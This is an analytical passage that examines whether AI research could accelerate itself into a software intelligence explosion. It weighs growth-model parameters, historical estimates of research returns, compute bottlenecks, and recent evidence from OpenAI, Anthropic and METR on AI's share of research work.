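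If ability depended smoothly on prediction error alone, it would also have started to rise seven times faster at that date. But ability also depends on later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same prediction error after initial training but capability scores of 127 and 149. It attributes the difference largely to o3's additional reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts.

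The scale itself can also produce an apparent jump. Lewis suggests that an apparent acceleration in 2024, visible in both METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, may partly come from newer tests that separate strong models more sharply. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in an index based on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, although it did find acceleration in other measures. Epoch AI offers a different possible explanation, that recent training had not focused on that benchmark's unusual conditions.

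### What a doubling of effective compute means

The numbers in an intelligence score are largely a matter of convention. Lewis notes that GPT-5 originally scored 2.7 on Epoch AI's index and now scores 150, because Epoch AI changed the scale. Even the relative sizes of the gaps between models depend on an assumed curve that connects ability to benchmark results, and other curves fit the data about as well. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by stipulating a standard scale. This keeps the calculations consistent, but it can't guarantee that equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in ability.

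A doubling of effective compute has a meaning outside the mathematical model. If a company doubles its training efficiency, developers who still use the old methods need twice as much compute to train an equally good model. To make this comparison, they only have to recognise when two models are equally good, not agree on what intelligence is or how much better one model is than another. Research labour also has a natural unit, at least in Ord's labour explosion, where labour is a number of copies.

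The condition for acceleration, θ × r > 1, therefore contains no intelligence score. It also does not depend on whether a modeller uses effective compute or, for example, its square, because squaring it would halve θ and double r, leaving the product and every forecast date unchanged. This is an advantage over the older argument, in which nobody could say whether a gain in intelligence was proportionate without first choosing a scale.

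However, the unit of effective compute is less stable than a metre or a second. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a method saves more compute in large training runs than in small ones, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference by plotting capability against the logarithm of training compute as a straight line. A method that raises the whole line saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but one that makes the line steeper saves more at some scales than at others, so no single number describes its efficiency.

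Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which better methods raise ability only while a company has enough compute to use them. A company with 1,000 units of compute can make its model 1,000 times as capable by improving its methods 1,000-fold, but any further improvement adds nothing. This limit would be a serious problem for a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens on a fixed stock of chips. But they also suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because their compute was growing, and might look for different methods if their stock of chips were fixed.

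### Combining efficiency and ability in one number

Effective compute measures training efficiency, but AI software also improves in other ways. Chan and colleagues distinguish efficiency improvements, which let new systems do the same tasks about as well with less compute or data, from capability improvements, which let them do new tasks or do old ones better. They think that a single measure of software should ideally include both, but that nobody yet knows how to weigh efficiency against capability, or how to weigh different kinds of each.

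The choice of weights can change whether progress appears to be accelerating. Suppose inference efficiency doubles three times in one year and once in the next, while training efficiency, which brings more capable models, doubles once and then twice. Whether software progress sped up depends on how many doublings of software the modeller counts for each doubling of training efficiency.

| Value of one training doubling | Software doublings in year 1 | Software doublings in year 2 | Progress |
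|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Slows down |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | Stays steady |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | Speeds up |

Both kinds of efficiency have natural units here, but their sum doesn't. Davidson and Houlden weight each improvement by how much it speeds up AI research. A forecaster interested in medicine might need different weights.

### Unlimited effective compute and limited ability

Ord's result about infinite growth applies only to similar measures, and effective compute may not be similar to general ability. If one measure can rise forever and another has a ceiling, the first can explode even though the second cannot.

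Reliability is a simple example. A system that fails once in 10 tasks is 90% reliable, one that fails once in 100 is 99% reliable, and one that never fails is 100% reliable. The average number of tasks between failures goes to infinity, while reliability only rises to 100%. Ord compares this to what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the choice of measure and disappears with a different one. He considers METR's time horizon somewhat similar. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

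Effective compute could go to infinity in a comparable way. Unlimited effective compute would solve many problems, but Ord warns that ability might still level off in domains where no computer can cleanly judge the quality of the output. Suppose half of a broad test is mathematics problems with checkable proofs, and half is decisions about a company's long-term strategy. As effective compute rises, AI approaches 100% on the mathematics but levels off at 60% on strategy. Its overall score never exceeds 80%, and if the best people score 90% on strategy, it never matches them on that half.

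Progress in training efficiency may be unusually easy to check, because a computer can measure how much compute a model needed to reach a given prediction error. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can quickly test which changes speed up their own progress, whereas biology may depend on slower and less reliable feedback from the real world. They also think AI might become superhuman in narrow domains such as mathematics long before it does so generally. The feedback loop could therefore keep improving the abilities that AI research needs for a long time, and produce systems far better than people at that work but worse at some other things.

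If AI research itself requires judgement that no computer can check, the same limit would slow the loop, because extra effective compute would add less and less research labour and θ would fall. It therefore matters which abilities level off, not just whether some do.

The limit might not last, since AI researchers could invent ways to train abilities that current methods can't. But effective compute would then be a poor measure of the improvement. If the old methods level off at 60% however much compute they use, and a new method reaches 70%, no multiple of the old compute would match it.

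Natural units give a definite meaning to the claim that training efficiency is improving at an accelerating rate, at least for a given baseline and size of training run. They can't determine θ, which represents how much more research AI does after each doubling. The growth equation also has no term for AI's other abilities, so even a correct value of θ wouldn't show whether an explosion in effective compute produced a system superior to people in general.

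## What estimates of past research productivity do and do not test

Progress accelerates if θ × r is above 1. Researchers have estimated r, the returns to research, from records of past progress, and these estimates are the main evidence that a software intelligence explosion is possible. But people did nearly all the research behind that progress, so the estimates contain no information about θ.

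### How researchers estimate r

The simplest method divides one growth rate by another. In the growth equation, the growth rate of A is proportional to L^λ × A^(−β). If software efficiency and research labour both grow at steady rates, this product has to stay constant, which requires

λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of A

and therefore

r = λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of L

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply this to computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the number of people publishing in the field gives an r of 1.45, which implies that the number of people doubled about every 13 months.

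This shortcut can give a badly wrong r when growth isn't steady. A team that stayed the same size for ten years would still make some progress, and dividing that progress by zero growth in labour would give an infinite r. The chess program Stockfish is a less extreme case. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year, while the number of tests its developers ran each day, a rough measure of research effort, grew by 23%. The ratio is about 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full growth equation to 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency, they got an r of 0.83.

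They had no such detailed record for computer vision, only the average rate of progress. So they started with a wide range of values for r, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5, and worked out which values fitted that average rate. This narrowed the range to between 0.82 and 2.42, with a median of 1.44. Davidson and Houlden start their calculation from this median and then adjust it.

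One trend provides little information about λ and β separately, because many pairs of values have the same ratio. For computer vision, the 90% intervals are 0.29 to 6.02 for λ and 0.22 to 4.05 for β. When θ is 1, the ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the individual values.

A single trend also can't show that the number of researchers matters at all. Erdil and colleagues could test this for the United States economy, where they had 67 years of data, but they couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. They found a statistically significant effect for Stockfish, but causation could also run the other way, since people tend to join a field when it is advancing quickly. For computer vision, they had to assume the growth equation held.

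### Estimates for three fields of AI

Ho and Whitfill extended this work for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a measure of research labour. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

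The uncertainty is large. Chan and colleagues report 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1.

The number of papers in a field is a doubtful measure of the work behind its progress. Language models use residual connections, which owe much to computer vision research, but a count of language papers leaves that research out. If the omitted research grew more slowly than the papers counted, total labour did too, and the true r is higher. Headcounts have a similar problem, because if a growing field has to recruit less able people, its labour, measured in researchers of a fixed quality, grows more slowly than its staff.

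Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of research input, based on OpenAI's staff and compute. Since late 2022, its staff had grown about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, and assumed that training efficiency for language models had improved about threefold a year. Input therefore grew slightly faster than efficiency, which gives an r of about 0.96.

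The result depends heavily on the rate of efficiency growth. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for language models that range from 1.5-fold a year in small training runs to tenfold a year when later stages of training are included. With the same growth in staff and compute, r would be 0.35 at the bottom of that range and 2.0 at the top, by this reference's calculation. The gap comes from disagreement about how much progress there has been, so it can arise even if nobody misjudges the difficulty of research.

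### The researchers were people

During the years these estimates cover, people developed better training methods, which produced better AI models, but those models did very little of the research that followed. The number of researchers grew because universities and companies recruited more people, so that growth cannot be used to estimate how many researchers a better model is worth.

Whitfill and Wu explicitly assume in their study of AI companies that all research labour before 2025 was human. They consider this assumption very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024, and they get similar results when they leave 2024 out.

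The estimates therefore inform λ and β, mostly their ratio, and modellers have to get θ from somewhere else. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits the link between better technology and AI research labour into two parameters. One determines how much more research each unit of compute supplies as technology improves, and the other determines how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. If people did every task in the historical record, modellers can't estimate either parameter from it.

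AI tools helped researchers a little towards the end of the period. An equation that counts only people has no term for AI labour, so the extra progress would make ideas look easier to find, which lowers β and raises r. A modeller who then multiplied this r by a separate θ would count the help twice.

Even r applies to AI researchers only if their work affects progress in the same way as people's. Cunningham and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and their single measure of research effort lets them use data on people to predict what AI will do. The assumption is reasonable if an AI researcher is a close substitute for a person. But if AI researchers duplicate one another's work more than people do, a λ estimated from people will be too high for AI researchers.

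The historical estimates can still be used to calculate how large θ would have to be for progress to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates put this threshold, 1/r, between about 0.5 and 0.8. Across all three of their intervals, it ranges from 0.3 to 2.6, which includes most of the values modellers have proposed for θ.

### One projection with three labour elasticities

Chan and colleagues base their projection on averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01) and set θ to 1. They take the first doubling time, 4.5 months, from a recent estimate of the current pace.

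The table repeats the projection with two other values of θ, 0.6 and 1.5, and everything else unchanged. The figures for these two values are this report's own calculations.

| θ | First three doublings (months) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.5, 5.1, 5.7 | 1.13 | Never |
| 1 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 | 0.76 | About 17 months |
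| 1.5 | 4.5, 2.1, 1.0 | 0.47 | Under 8 months |

When θ is 0.6, the exponent in the growth equation is 1.40 × 0.6 − 1.01, or −0.17, so progress slows. After 17 months, efficiency has risen about tenfold and the pace has fallen by about a third. Nine doublings take between five and six years, compared with about 17 months when θ is 1. When θ is 1.5, the exponent is 1.09, and efficiency would become infinite after about eight and a half months if the equation held for that long.

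All three projections fit the historical data equally well, because they use the same λ and β, and θ had no effect on progress while people did the research. More data on human researchers would narrow the range for r but wouldn't help choose between the projections.

The separate values of λ and β matter too. Halving both, to 0.70 and 0.505, keeps r the same and avoids the implausible λ above 1. With θ at 1, progress then takes about 32 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17. The 32-month figure is also this reference's own calculation. The historical trends can't rule out either pair of values.

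Another choice is the starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, which comes from companies that still rely heavily on people. The projection therefore leaves out any jump in speed when millions of AI researchers replace those people. Such a jump would shorten every doubling in proportion.

### Progress that depended on larger training runs

The numbers of chips and researchers both increased greatly over the period these estimates cover. Whether an intelligence explosion could happen with a fixed supply of chips depends partly on how much of the past progress came from research and how much from larger training runs.

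An earlier study estimated that the methods for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues investigated where this gain came from. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. Together, all the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9.

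Because the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, they then extrapolated to budgets typical of notable models in 2023, and could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Two changes supplied 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Switching to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data reduced it by another factor of 3.7. Both reductions are greater in large runs than in small ones.

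This can make research look productive when it isn't. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a company that discovers nothing new and uses the same modern design every year, but trains it with more and more compute. Its training efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. If the company's research staff grew 2.3-fold a year, as OpenAI's total staff did, the simple ratio of growth rates would give an r of about 0.6 using the LSTM figure.

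Removing 88% of the gain from estimates of r would be a mistake, however. Researchers had to invent the transformer before anyone could benefit from it in large runs, and a company with a fixed but very large stock of chips could get the full benefit of a similar new method as soon as it found one. But it would lose the further gain from using the same method in ever larger runs. Existing estimates of r don't separate these two gains, so they are probably too high for a company with fixed chips, but nobody knows by how much.

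Finding such a method might also be harder without more compute. A method that saves a lot of compute in large runs may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in small tests, so the company would have to choose which of thousands of unremarkable results to try in an expensive large run.

The 88% figure is uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and the extrapolation to 2023 budgets is sensitive to small errors in the measured trend. The experiments also leave out improvements in training data and reinforcement learning, which has driven much recent progress. Either could depend on scale more or less than the methods tested.

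### Whether researchers can replace experiments

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more compute for experiments, they might design better experiments, or they might just spend longer waiting for compute. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour can largely make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the fixed amount of compute eventually limits progress however many researchers there are.

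Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their estimate is the percentage change in compute per employee for each 1% change in the ratio of wages to compute prices. If companies buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, compute and employees are probably good substitutes.

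Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. In the first, the input is the raw amount of compute, and σ is 2.58, so researchers can replace compute fairly easily. In the second, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. Here σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

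The table shows what these values imply if compute stays fixed and labour rises 1,000-fold. The calculation is this reference's own and gives labour and compute equal weight. The last column applies when θ is 1.

| σ | Increase in research input | Progress accelerates if |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | About 330-fold | λ is greater than β |
| 1 | About 32-fold | Half of λ is greater than β |
| 0.5 | Just under twofold | β is negative |
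| 0 | None | β is negative |

A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. So if the second version is right, the extra labour from a large θ would have almost no effect.

The data aren't good enough to settle which version is right. The first uses more reliable figures, but if raw compute were the correct input, allowing for the size of the largest training runs shouldn't change the estimate, and doing so changes it completely. The second also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much compute for research as for training. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that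 number is one of the two inputs whose effect they were trying to measure.

The one-third figure may also be far too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. An error that was the same for every company and year would not affect the estimates of σ, since the method uses only changes in the ratio of compute to staff. But if companies shifted towards experiments over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

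Ho and Whitfill consider the intermediate case, where σ is 1. If compute accounts for two thirds of research input, only a third of r remains when compute is fixed. Their central estimates of r then fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Progress would accelerate only if θ were above about 1.6 for the highest estimate and 2.5 for the lowest, so a θ of 1 would not be enough. Davidson and Houlden's value of 2 would be enough for language models but not for the field with the lowest estimate.

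All of these results treat labour as a number of interchangeable researchers. A company that hires more people of the same quality may soon run short of experiments, while one with much better researchers could learn more from each experiment. Whitfill and Wu include one such skill in their second model, predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If researchers can make reliable predictions from experiments a thousandth of the size, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. They hold this skill constant, so it doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs in their model. If it improved with effective compute, the company could test more and more ideas on the same chips, and progress might accelerate even with a σ close to zero.

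## Whether AI research performance has followed effective compute

Past estimates of r contain no information about θ because people did the research. Inside the leading AI companies that has begun to change, so there should now be some direct evidence. If somebody knew the effective compute E behind two models, and the research labour L that each supplied on the same chips, the calculation would be simple:

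θ = log(L₂ / L₁) / log(E₂ / E₁)

But companies rarely publish both numbers for the same models. Most of the evidence is about general ability, performance on research tests or the amount of work AI does, and has to serve as a proxy for either the numerator or the denominator of the fraction.

### Abilities that rise together

Ordinary benchmarks would be a good guide to research ability if every ability improved in step with effective compute. Scores on different benchmarks do tend to rise together, which makes the Epoch Capabilities Index possible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, using the values that best reproduce the known scores. Because the method assumes a single capability, the index would still give each model one number if models differed in two separate ways. A high score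 therefore can't show that research ability has kept up with other abilities.

Factor analysis starts with a table of many models' scores and finds the combination of benchmarks that explains the most variation between models. *Safetywashing* (2024) used a similar method on safety benchmarks, which are meant to test whether a model behaves well. On many of them, one general capability component explained most of the variation, and scores also correlated strongly with training compute. This is evidence of a broad common factor, but the benchmarks didn't measure research performance.

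A large common factor can also easily arise without any self-improvement. If a set of models are scored on ten tests, and the correlation between any two tests is 0.7, one factor explains (1 + 9 × 0.7) / 10, or 73%, of the variance. This would be true even if no model had helped to build another, and the scores were correlated only because some companies spent more than others on training compute, which improved results on every test.

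A common cause of this kind does not count against θ, since the models assume that effective compute drives research ability. The problem is that a correlation does not measure how much ability rises with compute. An ability that rises by 1% with each doubling of compute and one that rises by 100% can both correlate perfectly with compute, but only the second would add much research labour.

Experiments that vary the training budget are better evidence because they show how compute affects scores. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple varied the budget while keeping the ratio of training data to model size fixed. They found that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in the training budget. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute halves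 the logarithm, accuracy goes from 50% to 71%, then 84%, then 92%.

Performance can follow compute predictably, but nobody can tell from the curve how many researchers a rise from 84% to 92% is equivalent to.

### Research tests across model generations

Tests of research tasks measure research performance more directly. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports results for this test and several others.

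| Task | Human result | Earlier AI result | Later AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up training code | 4-fold, in four to eight hours | About 3-fold (May 2025) | About 52-fold (April 2026) |
| Choose a better next step than a researcher who went off course | The researcher's own choice | Better in 51% of cases (November 2025) | Better in 64% of cases (April 2026) |
| Reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data | The published results | About 20% success (2024) | Close to 100% (fifteen months later) |
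| Get a weak model to supervise a stronger one | 23% of the possible gain | None given | 97% of the possible gain (April 2026) |

Converting the 52-fold speedup on the first task into research labour requires knowing how long a person would need to achieve it. A 4-fold speedup is two doublings, and a 52-fold speedup is 5.7. If every doubling took a person equally long, reaching 52-fold would take 11 to 23 hours. If each doubling took twice as long as the last, it would take 68 to 136 hours. A person might also run out of ideas before reaching it. The same score could therefore mean that the AI replaces a few days of work or several weeks, and it would be hard to find out which without paying people to attempt the task.

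The supervision task doesn't separate the effect of better researchers from the effect of more of them, which an estimate of θ for the second channel would need to do. Two researchers worked on the task for about a week, or perhaps 80 hours between them. The AI agents did far better, but they worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as many, and used about $18,000 of compute. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

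Choosing the next step is the closest measure in the table to research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction, showed AI models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the 64% result doesn't mean that AI has better judgement than its researchers in general. The rise of 13 percentage points over time is more meaningful, though with only 129 cases it is about twice the difference that chance alone would typically produce, if the two sets of results are independent.

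Chan and colleagues cite further evidence that AI can sometimes predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. They also note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A model can therefore be far better than people at speeding up code but worse at finding out why an experiment failed.

These tests leave little doubt that newer models are better at research tasks. Effective compute has presumably risen too, but the results don't report it for each model, so they don't show how closely performance has followed it. The models also differed in their later training, so estimating θ would require knowing how much of the improvement came from effective compute and how much from later training.

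The abilities of the best models are also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty in METR's more recent tests. Once a model completes nearly every task in a benchmark, further improvement in its research ability barely affects the score, so an estimate of θ from that score would be too low.

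### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure AI's work

Companies can count the research tasks that AI does for them instead of relying on artificial tests. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would take. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

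An earlier report from September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company made similar estimates. An AI classifier judged whether an agent had succeeded at each task, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that data had needed at least one human intervention, so success with help is a very different measure from success without it.

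Researchers also choose what to give the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed during the year, and that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise. Suppose a team gives agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks. At the October success rates, the agents succeed at 52% of them overall. If monitoring grows to three quarters of the tasks, the overall rate rises to about 66%, even though the agents haven't improved.

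Even a real doubling of the success rate doesn't double research output. Suppose a team does only two-to-four-hour tasks and loses no time when an agent fails. If the share of tasks that agents complete rises from 23% to 46%, the share left for people falls from 77% to 54%. The same people can therefore finish about 1.4 times as much work (0.77 / 0.54). Checking the agents' work would reduce the gain further.

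Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of the share of the company's research and development that AI leads. The index does not measure whether AI research performance has followed effective compute. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built it. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude judge rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The index weights tasks by the human working time they take.

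By August, Claude led 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February. Leading means it could do most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. None of the work in the sample was fully autonomous, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

The rise from 1% to 26% looks much more dramatic than OpenAI's doubling partly because it measures how much work crossed a threshold. If a model was almost good enough to lead many kinds of work in February, a modest improvement could have put them all over the threshold by August. If AI did 26% of the work without any supervision, people would have 74% left to do instead of 99%, so they could get through about 1.3 times as much. The true gain may be larger, because AI also helps with work that people still lead, and the 26% doesn't include that help.

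The share of code that AI writes is an even less direct measure of research progress. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and in the second quarter the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research had guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, engineers might be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code.

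Some estimates of how much AI adds to people's work come from surveys. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up in return for three months' access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. If that is an even trade, 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, so agents multiply each person's labour by about 1.7.

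| What the measure compares | Company | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer, 2026 and 2024 | Anthropic | 8 |
| Staff estimate of output with and without AI | Anthropic | 4 |
| Staff willing to work with agents and without them | OpenAI | 1.7 |
| Recent and past pace of improvement on benchmarks | Anthropic | 1.9 |

The figures come from different months and two companies, so the differences between them don't precisely measure how much of the gain in writing code fails to translate into progress. But the direction of the differences is what we would expect if tasks that are hard to automate become the main bottlenecks, as OpenAI predicts in its September report.

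The headcount question is the most useful for estimating θ because it measures AI in units of human labour, as the definition of research labour requires. But it is hypothetical, and it gives the value of agents at only one time. To calculate a labour elasticity, OpenAI would also need answers to the same question about an older model, and the difference in effective compute between the two models.

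Counting working hours would give a very different result. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If each of those workdays were worth a day of human work, agents would have multiplied research labour by almost seven. The respondents who would give up 40% of their team evidently didn't value the agents' work that highly, and OpenAI's researchers complained in interviews about the agents' judgement.

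### The speedup at Anthropic

The pace of a company's progress is closer to what the growth equation describes, because it reflects every bottleneck. From August to October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and unreleased models and interviewed its staff. It measured improvement on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

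This is the strongest published evidence that AI labour has sped up AI research as a whole. Nobody can observe the same company in the same months without AI, so METR had to infer AI's contribution by considering what else could have caused the change. It ruled out faster growth in training compute, according to Globaia, but thought causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

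Training is not the only use of compute, however. Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. He borrows an equation from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs increase by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in doublings. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half.

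The estimate of θ depends heavily on whether the supply of research compute accelerated. Four fifths of a doubling in speed is a factor of about 1.74. If compute rose in proportion, labour only had to rise by the same factor, or 0.8 doublings. If compute didn't accelerate, labour must have risen by a factor of 2.7, or about 1.45 doublings, because extra labour has less effect on its own. By this reference's own calculation, assuming that compute rose in proportion gives an estimate of θ 45% lower than assuming it didn't accelerate, for the same change in effective compute.

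Tadepalli's argument depends on Anthropic having increased its research compute in this way, and an incentive to do so doesn't prove that it did. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the question either, because a company can move chips between training and research.

A more sceptical explanation is that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running series of comments. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. Nostalgebraist observes that this earlier speedup was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's trend bent upwards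 only in late 2025, by about the same factor.

OpenAI's doubling is a good precedent for his explanation, because AI agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused it. A company can therefore double its pace by adopting a better training method, without much help from AI agents. On the other hand, METR had access to Anthropic's staff and internal data, and it also allows for other causes in late 2025, when the bend appeared. Both explanations could be partly right if reinforcement learning started the speedup and AI labour accounted for more of it by October.

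Davidson takes the assessment as evidence that better models supply more labour than he had thought. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he divides the feedback loop into three steps: a higher capability score brings more research labour, more labour brings more total research effort, and more effort brings a higher score. The first step corresponds most closely to θ. He argues that a moderate increase in the score recently led to a large increase in labour. He adds that anyone who doubts this should instead raise their estimate of the third step to explain why progress got faster.

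That conclusion would be right if the inputs other than AI labour had stayed on trend. If research compute also grew faster, the pace of progress could have doubled even with every step as weak as before. This possibility also weakens Davidson's argument that a twofold speedup rules out the strongest views about compute bottlenecks, since compute may have grown along with the labour. He still considers bottlenecks plausible at a later stage, and changes his view of an intelligence explosion only moderately.

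### The fall in OpenAI's prediction error

OpenAI has recorded its models' prediction error as log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model.

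All the scores come from testing base models, which have finished pretraining (the initial training) but not the later stages, on the same held-out text. Between 2022 and early 2026, error fell by about 0.022 a year across the 13 models OpenAI listed. Cotra and Denain calculated for METR that it fell by 0.156 a year after a bend in the trend in February 2026. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the factor of seven.

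For a given kind of text, lower pretraining error means more effective compute in pretraining, whether from larger training runs or better methods. The record is therefore evidence that effective compute has accelerated, but it doesn't measure how much research the resulting models can do.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that before the bend, error differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Chan and colleagues describe how, over roughly the same years, AI went from doing research tasks that take an expert seconds to doing ones that take hours or days.

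So research ability improved enormously while this measure of effective compute hardly moved, and putting the two into the formula for θ would give an absurdly large number. This suggests that pretraining error leaves out most of what made these models better researchers, as GPT-4o and o3 also illustrated. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), although he considers pretraining error excellent for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining.

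A defender of the standard models can reasonably reply that effective compute should include the later stages of training, but that would require deciding how much extra pretraining a given amount of reinforcement learning is equivalent to.

The flat stretch also makes the factor of seven less informative than it seems. If a company makes almost no progress in pretraining for three years, any return to progress will look like a huge acceleration. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, about half a year of progress at the 2026 rate, and no AI agents contributed to it.

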